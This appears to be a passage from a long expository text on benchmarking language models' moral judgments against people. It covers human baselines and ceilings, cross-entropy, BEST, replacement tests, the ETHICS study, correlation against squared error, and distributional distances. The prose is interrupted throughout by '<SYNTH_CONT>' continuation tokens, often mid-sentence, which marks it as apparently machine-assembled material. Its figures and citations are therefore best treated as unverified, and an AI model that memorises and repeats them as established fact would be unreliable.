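When a model predicts the whole verdict distribution, a common score is the *cross-entropy*. For each person's verdict, take the probability that the model gave to that verdict, then take the negative of its logarithm. The average over people is the cross-entropy, and lower values are better. If *pⱼ* is the share of people who give verdict *j* and *qⱼ* is the model's probability for it, the score splits into two parts:

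−Σ *pⱼ* ln *qⱼ* = −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ* + Σ *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

The first part, the *entropy* of people's verdicts, measures how divided people are and is the same for any model. The second part, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the model's own error. It is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the share of people who gave each verdict. The table shows both parts for an item that 70 percent of people find acceptable.

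| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Cross-entropy | Human entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.611 | 0.778 |

For cross-entropy, the "ceiling" is the lowest possible score, 0.611, and the remaining gap is the divergence. The best strategy differs from the one for matching a random person. A model completely certain of the majority verdict would match as many people as possible, but its cross-entropy would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a verdict that 30 percent of people hold.

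### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

In the calculations for single items, we assumed that we knew how the population divides. Real datasets contain only a few votes per item, and small panels tend to look more united than the population. Three people drawn from a 70–30 population are unanimous 37 percent of the time. On average, the most common verdict gets 79 percent of their votes, so using that share as the ceiling would set it nine points too high. The average entropy of their votes is 0.40 instead of 0.61. Subtracting this from the cross-entropy of a perfect predictor would give a divergence of 0.21 instead of zero.

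It is hard to get people to predict whole distributions, so there is no human baseline for cross-entropy. Lourie and colleagues therefore designed BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), which estimates the score of an imaginary oracle that knows how the population divides on every story but not which of its members voted.

The method treats the votes on a story as independent random draws from the population. If the share of the population favouring each verdict were known, a *multinomial distribution* would give the probability of every possible tally. Since these shares are unknown, the method starts with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how probable different sets of shares are before seeing a story's votes. Its parameters work like imaginary votes for each verdict. Lourie and colleagues fit them to the whole dataset by choosing the values that make the observed tallies most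 probable. If most stories have lopsided tallies, the fitted distribution will give more probability to lopsided shares.

Adding a story's real votes to the imaginary ones gives an updated distribution for that story. Suppose the fitted parameters are 2 for "acceptable" and 1 for "wrong", and all three voters choose "acceptable". The updated parameters are 5 and 1, so the expected share for "acceptable" is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 1.00 from the raw votes alone.

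Finally, Lourie and colleagues draw a set of shares for every story from these updated distributions, treat the shares as the oracle's predictions, and score them against the actual votes. If the score requires a single verdict, the oracle gives the most probable one. They repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times, and BEST is the average score.

They tested the estimator on simulated data, where they could calculate the oracle's true score. The error was at most 0.6 percent on data resembling their forum stories. With only three annotators per item, it rose to 3.1 percent for macro F1 (a measure explained below) and 1.1 percent for accuracy and cross-entropy. The error was also at most 1.1 percent when the true shares came from a mixture of distributions that no single Dirichlet describes.

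Forum voting may violate the assumption of independent votes, because readers can see other people's comments before they respond. If early comments sway later voters, the tallies will be more lopsided than if readers had judged independently. A predictor given only the story can't account for which way the early comments went, so BEST would overestimate the ceiling. The method also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdicts, which would be false if divisive stories attracted more voters.

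Lourie and colleagues used BEST on two tests. The Anecdotes are the forum stories, with five possible verdicts about who was in the wrong. The Dilemmas are pairs of short descriptions of actions, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs". Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. *Macro F1* is the average of the model's scores on each verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Missed cases and false alarms both lower a verdict's score.

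| Test and score | Best model in 2020 | Human baseline | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes, macro F1 (higher is better) | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Dilemmas, macro F1 (higher is better) | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Anecdotes, cross-entropy (lower is better) | 1.030 | – | 0.742 |
| Dilemmas, cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.566 | – | 0.498 |

The models were versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, that the researchers trained on these tasks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But they still show how misleading the baseline can be. It is close to the ceiling on the Dilemmas, but on the Anecdotes a model could match a typical person and still score more than 0.2 below the ceiling.

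The cross-entropies are easier to interpret when compared with the score of a model that ignores the text. On the Dilemmas, such a model would give each action a probability of one half and score 0.693. The best model covered about two-thirds of the distance between that score and the ceiling. On the Anecdotes, a model that gave every story the forum's overall shares of verdicts would score roughly 1.13, estimated from the shares in a separate part of the data. The best model covered only about a quarter of the distance between that score and the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had learned simple ethical judgments fairly well and that much of the difficulty was in understanding long stories.

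### How many people a model is worth

A panel of one person scores at the human baseline, and an infinitely large panel that combines its verdicts in the best way scores at the ceiling. Resnick and colleagues use panels of intermediate size to measure models. They plot a *power curve* of a panel's expected score against its size and find the smallest panel that outscores the model. That panel's size is the model's *rater equivalence*.

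Suppose again that every item splits people 70 to 30 and that the score is the chance of matching another randomly chosen person. One person scores 58 percent, the majority of three scores 61 percent and the majority of five scores 63 percent. A panel of four that breaks ties at random does no better than three. A model that scores 62 percent therefore has a rater equivalence of five, although it is still eight points below the ceiling of 70 percent.

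The result depends on how the panel members' verdicts are combined, because a poor method weakens the panel and makes the model look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method that turns the panel's labels into a probability for each label the next person might give, and they prove that it is optimal when the score is cross-entropy. The measure also needs a lot of data, since comparing a model with a panel of five requires at least six verdicts on an item, five for the panel and one to score against.

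### Putting the model on the panel

Researchers who want to save money on annotators need to know whether a model can replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does at least as well as the person in half or more of these comparisons. It gets an allowance because it is much cheaper, from 0.10 for crowd workers to 0.20 for experts. On ten datasets of language and image tasks, some of the six models tested could replace people, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

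This test requires every annotator to judge the same items, so it can't be used with forum votes. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its procedure draws a random sample of items, takes three human verdicts on each and calculates an agreement coefficient, normally Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three verdicts on each item with the model's and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by significantly less than 10 percent, tested at the 5 percent level.

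The 10 percent allowance lets the model disagree with people about 15 percent more than they disagree with each other, because only two of the three pairs on a mixed panel include the model. This assumes the model uses each verdict about as often as people do.

Omar and colleagues report a more recent result on the same kind of data, from experiments that included 300 of the Anecdotes. Panels of three people had an alpha of 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra left it almost unchanged at 0.39. Replacing one with a small open model lowered it, to 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B. The alpha of 0.45 implies an alpha of about 0.49 between Gemini and individual people, again assuming that Gemini used each verdict about as often as they did.

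So at least one recent model is above the human baseline on these stories, whereas the best model of 2020 was well below it. Omar and colleagues did not estimate the ceiling, so we can't tell from this how close Gemini is to it. Any model that reliably gives the majority verdict will raise a panel's agreement, because it dissents less often than people do. The replacement tests all use the baseline as their standard, so a model can pass them with a considerable residual gap.

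A pass means even less when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass. It never did when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This would exclude the rules of thumb that Galarnyk and colleagues studied, on which human alpha was slightly negative.

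A model can also pass while ignoring a minority's views. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, a model that followed the larger group passed often, and one that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the pool. They found a milder version of this in real ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool, but only one of those four also passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

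For studies of disagreement, it may be better to require the model to be statistically indistinguishable from a person, as the procedure in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* does. A model then fails if it raises agreement too much. Omar and colleagues offer a similar variant of their test, but it needs many more items. With 300 items, it accepted only 52 percent of simulated models that were exactly as noisy as the people.

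### When disagreement counts as error

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, also treated models as additional annotators, but they assumed each item has a true label. The labels mark whether a text expresses one of five kinds of moral value, such as care or fairness, so a person could agree that a post appeals to loyalty while thinking the post itself is wrong.

Skorski and Landowska used a version of the *Dawid-Skene model*, a statistical method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. An annotator who usually agrees with the others gets low error rates, and the method gives that annotator's labels more weight. They added one language model at a time to the human annotators of three collections of tweets, news and Reddit comments, then ranked the humans and models by estimated accuracy.

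The language models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4 percent of the moral content that the method estimated to be present, while people missed 52.7 percent. The models were also more likely to find moral content that wasn't there (16.1 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for people). Skorski and Landowska conclude that people tend to overlook moral content. To support this, they report that an independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the AI had found substantially more moral content than people did, and sided with the AI on most of them.

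The ranking can't measure the human ceiling for verdicts, because the Dawid-Skene model treats all disagreement as error. For the refusal to babysit, it would estimate one true answer, probably "acceptable", and count the 30 people who chose "wrong" as mistaken. An AI model that always gave the majority verdict would then look more accurate than most people, even though it had only left out their disagreement.

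The method is also somewhat circular, because the language model's own labels help determine the estimated truth. Tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human labels each on average, but the news texts had only about 1.3. For many news texts, the language model supplied half of the evidence about the correct answer, and several of its highest rankings were on that collection.

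## Agreement with the majority verdict and with average ratings

Models' moral judgments look most like people's when researchers score them against a single human answer for each item, either the majority verdict or the average rating. Recent models match the majority on nearly nine items in ten, and a model's ratings can correlate with people's averages at 0.95 or more. The published figures don't establish that these models judge about as well as a person would.

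### The 500-item study

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The benchmark tests whether models can predict widespread moral judgments, so it favours cases on which most people agree.

Machidon and colleagues took 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five domains, and left out those that a reader could settle from facts or word associations alone. In the deontology items, for example, one person mentions a duty, another offers an excuse, and the judge decides whether the excuse is reasonable. Every domain has two possible verdicts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and seven models judged the same items under the same rules.

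Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the annotators' majority on 88.9% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. With 500 items, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so these results don't show which of the three agrees most with the majority. Four smaller open models scored between 78.5% and 85.9%.

The averages hide large differences between domains. The three leading models matched the majority on 91% to 94% of the commonsense items but only 82% to 88% of the justice items. In one justice item, a seller expects a customer to recommend him because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this expectation reasonable, but the leading models did not. Gemma 12B, an open model, scored 91.0% on commonsense morality and 50.5% on utilitarianism, where random guessing would score about 50%.

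### Two figures of 0.88

Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.1% of the items, while the models agreed with the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9%. These similar figures don't establish parity, because a typical person also matches a majority more often than they match another individual.

We can estimate how much more often from the paper's own figures. When three annotators choose between two verdicts, they are either unanimous, so that all three pairs agree, or split two to one, so that one pair in three agrees. If *u* is the share of unanimous items, then

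*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.881,

which gives *u* = 0.82. An annotator always matches the majority on a unanimous item and does so two-thirds of the time on a split one. That comes to 0.94 of all items.

This figure overstates how well each annotator agrees with the majority, because the annotator's own vote helps decide it. Without that vote, the other two annotators agree on 88.1% of the items. All three agree on 82%, so the third matches the other two on 82/88.1, or 93%, of the items where those two agree. Even 93% is too high, because it leaves out the items on which the other two disagree, which are among the hardest.

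A fair comparison needs a person scored against the majority of three other people, as the models were. The study scored nobody this way, but we can calculate limits for such a person's score. Suppose an item divides the population into shares *p* and 1 − *p*, and let *q* = *p*(1 − *p*). Two random people agree with probability 1 − 2*q*, and a person matches the majority of three others with probability 1 − *q* − 4*q*². Pairwise agreement of 0.881 fixes the average of *q* at about 0.06 but does not determine how *q* varies between items. If every item divides people equally, at about 94 to 6, the typical person scores 0.93. If 76 percent of items are unanimous in the population and the other items divide it evenly, the typical person scores 0.88.

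| Comparison | Share of items | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.881 | Reported |
| One annotator with the majority, own vote included | 0.94 | Calculated |
| One annotator with the other two, when those agree | 0.93 | Calculated |
| One person with the majority of three others | 0.88 to 0.93 | Calculated |
| Leading models with the majority of three annotators | 0.883 to 0.889 | Reported |

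The leading models could therefore be level with a typical person or about four points behind. The human ceiling is even less certain. A perfect predictor would score 0.99 if all items were equally divisive, but only 0.88 if items were either unanimous or evenly split, because nobody can predict which way three people will lean on an evenly split item. The remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about ten points. Scoring the unanimous and split items separately would narrow this range, as would adding more annotators.

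Cohen's kappa seems to put the models well ahead, with values of 0.849 to 0.857 for the three leading models against a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755 for the annotators. These can't be compared either. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each value:

expected agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

The agreement expected by chance is (0.889 − 0.857)/0.143, or about 0.22, for Claude and (0.881 − 0.755)/0.245, or about 0.51, for the annotators. Two judges who choose between two verdicts and agree 89 percent of the time can't have an expected agreement as low as 0.22, so the models' kappa was probably calculated with the verdicts of different domains ("morally wrong", "unreasonable" and so on) as separate categories. With the annotators' expected agreement of 0.51, the leading models' kappa would be 0.76 to 0.77, and almost all of their lead over the annotators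 would disappear.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

Machidon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people and models give the same reasons when they reach the same verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 studies in their survey asked models for justifications. In the 500-item study, a judge who found an act wrong in the commonsense items could choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and promises, the overlap is 1/3. For questions with a single answer, the researchers used pairwise agreement.

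| Question about reasons | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, deontology items (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why an expectation is reasonable or not (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasize that the leading models agree with each other about reasons far more than they agree with people. But the first two columns matter more for the size of the gap. A person and a model overlap only 0.03 to 0.10 less than two people do, so most of the mismatch in reasons would remain if another person took the model's place. The middle column also pools the leading models with the weaker open ones, so the leading models may overlap with people more than its figures show.

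The remaining differences follow a pattern that is clearest in the deontology items, where models tended to call an excuse morally wrong when people called it irrelevant. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as *irrelevant* to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as *morally wrong*. Across the domain, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9 percent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 percent of the time. Several models even called "I walked him yesterday" a morally wrong excuse for not walking the dog soon, though all three annotators called it irrelevant. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did, although it was the principle people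 chose most often in these items.

This could matter for new cases. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a judge that had been reacting to the theft might accept it. Part of the difference may also come from how the judges understood the options, since "morally wrong" could describe either the excuse or the theft it mentions. The human percentages come from only five people with a similar Central European background.

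The reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reasons only as what the models express. They cite research in which plausible explanations of an output did not match what had caused it. People's stated reasons are open to the same doubt. Still, the expressed reasons vary independently of the verdicts. Claude and Gemini matched the majority almost equally often, but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from people's. To find out whether a verdict depends on a particular feature of a case, researchers have to change that feature and ask again. The best example of this uses ratings.

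### A correlation of 0.95

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios from five published psychology papers. The scenarios included stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. People had already rated how moral or immoral each act was, and the model's ratings correlated with their averages at 0.95. In one of the five sets, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group.

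Before the test, Dillion and colleagues showed the model 16 other scenarios from that set with their ratings. A model can learn from such examples how people use the scale, so the task partly asked for the model's own verdict and partly asked it to predict people's ratings. The researchers also checked that the model had not simply memorized the scenarios.

They called the result "just one anecdote" and listed cases where the model disagreed with people. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and the model judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They concluded that a model can act as only one participant and that language models won't fully replace people in research. Even so, the number became a standard reference in the debate over whether models could replace human participants. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in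 *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in several ways.

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied one of the five sets of scenarios, led a study that reached a much less favourable conclusion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings by GPT-4o and the same version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The correlations were again high, but ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

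The models also used few distinct ratings across the 60 situations. One used 9 and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. Some of this clumping is inevitable, because an average over many people can take almost any value, such as 2.87, but a single person answering in whole points can't give that rating.

### What a correlation leaves out

The two studies are compatible, because a correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Suppose people's average ratings of three acts are −2, 0 and 2, and a model's are −4, 0 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model is two points off on two of the three acts.

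The *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the ratings, does register this. If the model's ratings have mean *m*₁ and standard deviation *s*₁, people's averages have mean *m*₂ and standard deviation *s*₂, and *r* is the correlation between them, then

mean squared error = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)² + 2*s*₁*s*₂(1 − *r*).

This is because the mean squared error is the squared difference of the means plus the variance of the differences. That variance is *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂, and adding and subtracting 2*s*₁*s*₂ gives the last two terms. Pandit and Schuller (2019) use an equivalent equation in a proof in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient, and the Mean Square*. The first term is large when the model is more lenient or harsher than people overall, and the second when its ratings are more or less spread out than theirs.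 Only the third depends on the correlation. In the example with three acts, all of the error, 2.67, comes from the second term.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) provide real ratings for this formula in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". In the United States, 374 people each rated one of the two versions of the list, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. On the original wordings, the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99.

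The table breaks down the error of one of these models, GPT-4o-mini. The figures are calculated from the average ratings and standard deviations that Schröder and colleagues published for each item. The last row shows how far a typical person's rating is from the average rating.

| Part of the error | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, squared | 0.02 | 0.01 |
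| Difference of standard deviations, squared | 0.78 | 4.85 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| **Mean squared error, GPT-4o-mini** | **1.00** | **9.06** |
| **Mean squared error, typical person** | **2.61** | **5.07** |

On the original wordings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's average ratings at 0.99 but still differ from them by about one point on a nine-point scale. Nearly four-fifths of the squared error comes from the wider spread of the model's ratings, which have a standard deviation of 3.77, compared with 2.89 for people's averages. The model's rating was more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 items, the same tendency that Grizzard's team found. The means hardly differ because the model's excess praise and excess blame cancel out.

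Some of the extra spread comes from comparing a single judge with an average. If 90 percent of people rate an act −4 and the rest rate it 0, the average is −3.6, although almost everyone rated it more severely. A model that rated the act −4 would leave out the dissenters, just as a model that always gives the majority verdict does. People's individual ratings of these 30 items have a standard deviation of about 3.3, so averaging may explain up to half of the difference between 2.89 and 3.77.

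On the original wordings, GPT-4o-mini's squared error was 1.00, much better than the human baseline of 2.61. But a predictor that knew the population's true averages would have an error of only about 0.01, because roughly 190 people rated each version. The model is close to the best achievable correlation but far from the best achievable squared error. With this many raters, even a small difference from the average is easy to detect, so a model can differ clearly from people on 52 of 60 situations and still be closer to the average than most individuals are.

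### How easy it is to correlate at 0.99

The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the 30 original scenarios are all clearly good or clearly bad. People's average ratings are between 2.4 and 3.4 for 16 of them and between −3.5 and −1.9 for the other 14. If a judge gave every good act one rating and every bad act another, those ratings would correlate with people's averages at 0.99, the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

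A better test is whether the model can rank acts within each group. Among the 14 bad acts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at 0.56. Among the 16 good acts, the correlation is −0.09, so the model's ratings don't help predict which good acts people admire most. Both correlations are imprecise because the groups are small and people rate the acts within each group similarly. The full set of 464 scenarios may contain more acts in the middle of the scale, which would make its correlation of 0.95 harder to achieve. But any correlation across both kind and cruel acts will mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

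Pandit and Schuller discuss a common alternative, the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which lowers the correlation when the means or standard deviations differ:

2*rs*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

It reaches 1 only when the two sets of ratings are identical. For GPT-4o-mini on the original wordings, it is 0.96. That is lower than 0.99 but still overstates the agreement, because the wide gap between the ratings of good and bad acts makes the denominator large compared with the error. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the mean squared error alongside the human baseline and ceiling.

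The changed wordings test whether the high correlations carry over to new cases. When the meaning changed, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. People rated shaving the elder slightly positively, at 0.48, while the model rated it −3.82, almost the same as shaming him. The model also rated a campaign to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners at 3.81, while people rated it −1.35. On these items the model's error was much larger than a typical person's.

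Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini fit that description, but the other two models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of it trained on data from psychology experiments, reacted more to the changes. All four models are old, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would handle the same sentences. Some of the new sentences are also strange, such as the one about a man who stops his wife from leaving earth, and people's ratings of them varied more. A rating near zero may therefore mean that people were unsure what the sentence described.

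Shrinking GPT-4o-mini's ratings by about a quarter, with a small shift, reduces its error on the items with their original wording from 1.00 to 0.15. On the items with changed wording, the same correction reduces the error only from 9.06 to about 5.1. Rescaling can fix ratings that are too extreme, but it can't correct misjudgments about which acts are good.

### Orientation and calibration

Newer models also rank cases in much the same order as people do but use the rating scale differently. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments from a large collection of hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults, dehumanizes or calls for violence. These are judgments about speech rather than about what someone should do, but the measurement problem is the same.

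Sachdeva and Boudol used the *many-facet Rasch model*, which separates how hateful a comment is from how demanding a question is and how readily a rater gives high ratings. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one equal the comment's hatefulness minus the question's difficulty, the strictness of the rater's threshold, and a fixed step for that answer. They estimated the comments' hatefulness once from people's answers and once from the models', and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models' thresholds were much higher for the gravest questions, on dehumanization, violence and genocide, than for the milder ones.

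On these three questions, the models didn't use the five answer options as steps in a consistent order. Yet they agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so high agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that their ratings measure degrees of anything. The original collection had also merged the five options on these questions into two, because people's use of them fitted the scale poorly.

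*Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) uses the same collection to divide a model's error differently. The method places each comment on six axes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, loyalty and purity. For each group the comments target, it estimates how strongly each axis predicts people's ratings and how strongly it predicts the model's, which gives two lists of six weights. *Orientation* measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is ½(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, and equals 1 when the relative weights are identical. *Calibration error* is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding weights.

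Suppose people's ratings depend only on care, with a weight of 0.4, and loyalty, with a weight of 0.2. A model with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 has a perfect orientation of 1 but a calibration error of 0.18, because it responds to both in the same proportion as people do but twice as strongly. A model with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 has an orientation of 0.9 and a smaller calibration error of 0.12, even though it gives loyalty more weight than care. Machidon and colleagues wanted to learn from stated reasons what a judge responds to, and this approach infers some of that from the ratings themselves. The result is still only a correlation, since a comment that scores high on one axis may differ from others in many ways.

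Chun measured orientation and calibration error for 40 models on 3,032 comments. Models' ratings were closest to people's where orientation was high and calibration error was low. Thirteen models scored well on both measures in their median target category, but 12 of them had at least one category with low calibration error and poor orientation. Chun suggests that rescaling could correct poor calibration, but that correcting poor orientation would need evidence or training specific to the category.

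A further claim is that orientation and calibration are linked in people but largely separate in models, because models learn moral concepts and strength of response at different stages of training. The evidence for this is weak. As orientation improved, calibration error fell more steeply among people (a slope of −1.32) than among models (−0.27). But orientation explained 76 percent of the variation in calibration error among models and only 56 percent among people, which is hard to reconcile with the two being more independent in models. The two measures also overlap by definition. In the example above, the model with reversed priorities reacts exactly as strongly as people do overall, so its whole calibration error comes from its orientation.

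## Comparing the spread of verdicts

Average ratings and majority verdicts don't show how many people disagree with them. Researchers compare the distributions of a model's verdicts and people's verdicts on each item to find out whether the model's are as divided. The distance between the two distributions is the *distributional gap*. Researchers can calculate it in several ways, which can favour different models.

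### Four ways to measure the gap

With two possible verdicts, the simplest measure is the absolute difference in shares. If 70 percent of people find the refusal to babysit acceptable and a model does so 55 percent of the time, the gap is 0.15. Total variation distance gives the same number and also works with three or more verdicts.

Now suppose people choose among four answers. Forty percent find the refusal clearly acceptable, 30 percent probably acceptable, 20 percent probably wrong and 10 percent clearly wrong. A harsh model gives the same four answers, in that order, 25, 30, 20 and 25 percent of the time. The total variation distance is ½(0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's.

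*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with the midpoint between them, *m*, which is 32.5, 30, 20 and 17.5 percent in this case. It is the average of their Kullback-Leibler divergences from that midpoint:

½ Σ *pⱼ* ln(*pⱼ* / *mⱼ*) + ½ Σ *qⱼ* ln(*qⱼ* / *mⱼ*)

For the harsh model, this is ½(0.027 + 0.024) = 0.025. The order of the two distributions doesn't matter, and the result stays finite even if some people hold a verdict the model never gives. The maximum is 0.693 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers report the square root, which turns 0.025 into 0.16. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) contains all three versions in different tables, so it helps to check which one a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another's.

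*Wasserstein distance*, which is for ordered answers, measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it by adding up the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. In our example, people's cumulative shares are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the harsh model's are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75. Each pair differs by 0.15, so the distance is 0.45, which is equivalent to moving 15 percent of the answers three steps.

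The table adds a mild model, which often replaces "clearly acceptable" with "probably acceptable", and a lenient model, which never answers "clearly wrong". The third column merges the four answers into "acceptable" and "wrong".

| Judge | Shares, from clearly acceptable to clearly wrong | Difference in share "acceptable" | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
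| People | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| Mild model | 0.15, 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | **0** | 0.25 | 0.048 | **0.25** |
| Harsh model | 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.025** | 0.45 |
| Lenient model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.037 | 0.30 |

Each model comes first on at least one measure. Total variation depends only on how many answers are misplaced, so the lenient model comes first. Jensen-Shannon divergence also accounts for how common each answer is, and losing 10 points raises it more when the loss removes a small group entirely than when it trims a large one. The mild model comes first on Wasserstein distance because its misplaced answers are off by only one step. But Wasserstein distance treats every step as equal, although the step from "probably acceptable" to "probably wrong" reverses the verdict and the others only change its strength.

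A model can score low on any of these measures and still leave out an opinion that some people hold. The lenient model's Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.037, yet it never gives an answer that one person in ten holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking separately for missing minority answers.

Rankings change with the measure in real data too. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had open models answer 59 survey questions about the economy as members of the US public. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model had an average total variation distance of 0.274 from people, slightly worse than the 0.271 for spreading answers evenly over the four options. On Wasserstein distance it did much better than the even spread, 0.443 against 0.582, because its misplaced answers tended to be near the right ones. The choice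 of measure doesn't always matter. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people's and models' solutions to puzzles, and on all three distances every pair of models was closer together than any model was to people.

### Predicting a population or a person

Unlike scores based on matching individuals, all four distances reward a model for splitting its verdicts in the same proportions as people do. In the babysitting example, a model that always gives the majority verdict matches more individuals than one that samples verdicts 70 to 30, but its distributional gap is 0.30 and the other model's is zero. Which model is better depends on whether it is meant to predict one person's verdict or represent a population's.

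Some scores that sound like tests of human likeness reward giving the majority verdict. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses a kind of Turing test that draws one answer from the model and one from a person and checks which is more typical of people. If people split 70 to 30 and ties count as half, a model that samples answers in the same proportions scores 50 percent, as a person would, while a model that always gives the majority verdict scores 65 percent. The paper acknowledges this and also uses distances between distributions.

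The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, a series of competitions for systems that model disagreement among annotators, test both abilities. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which drew entries from 15 teams. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, not morality, but the same scores would work for moral verdicts.

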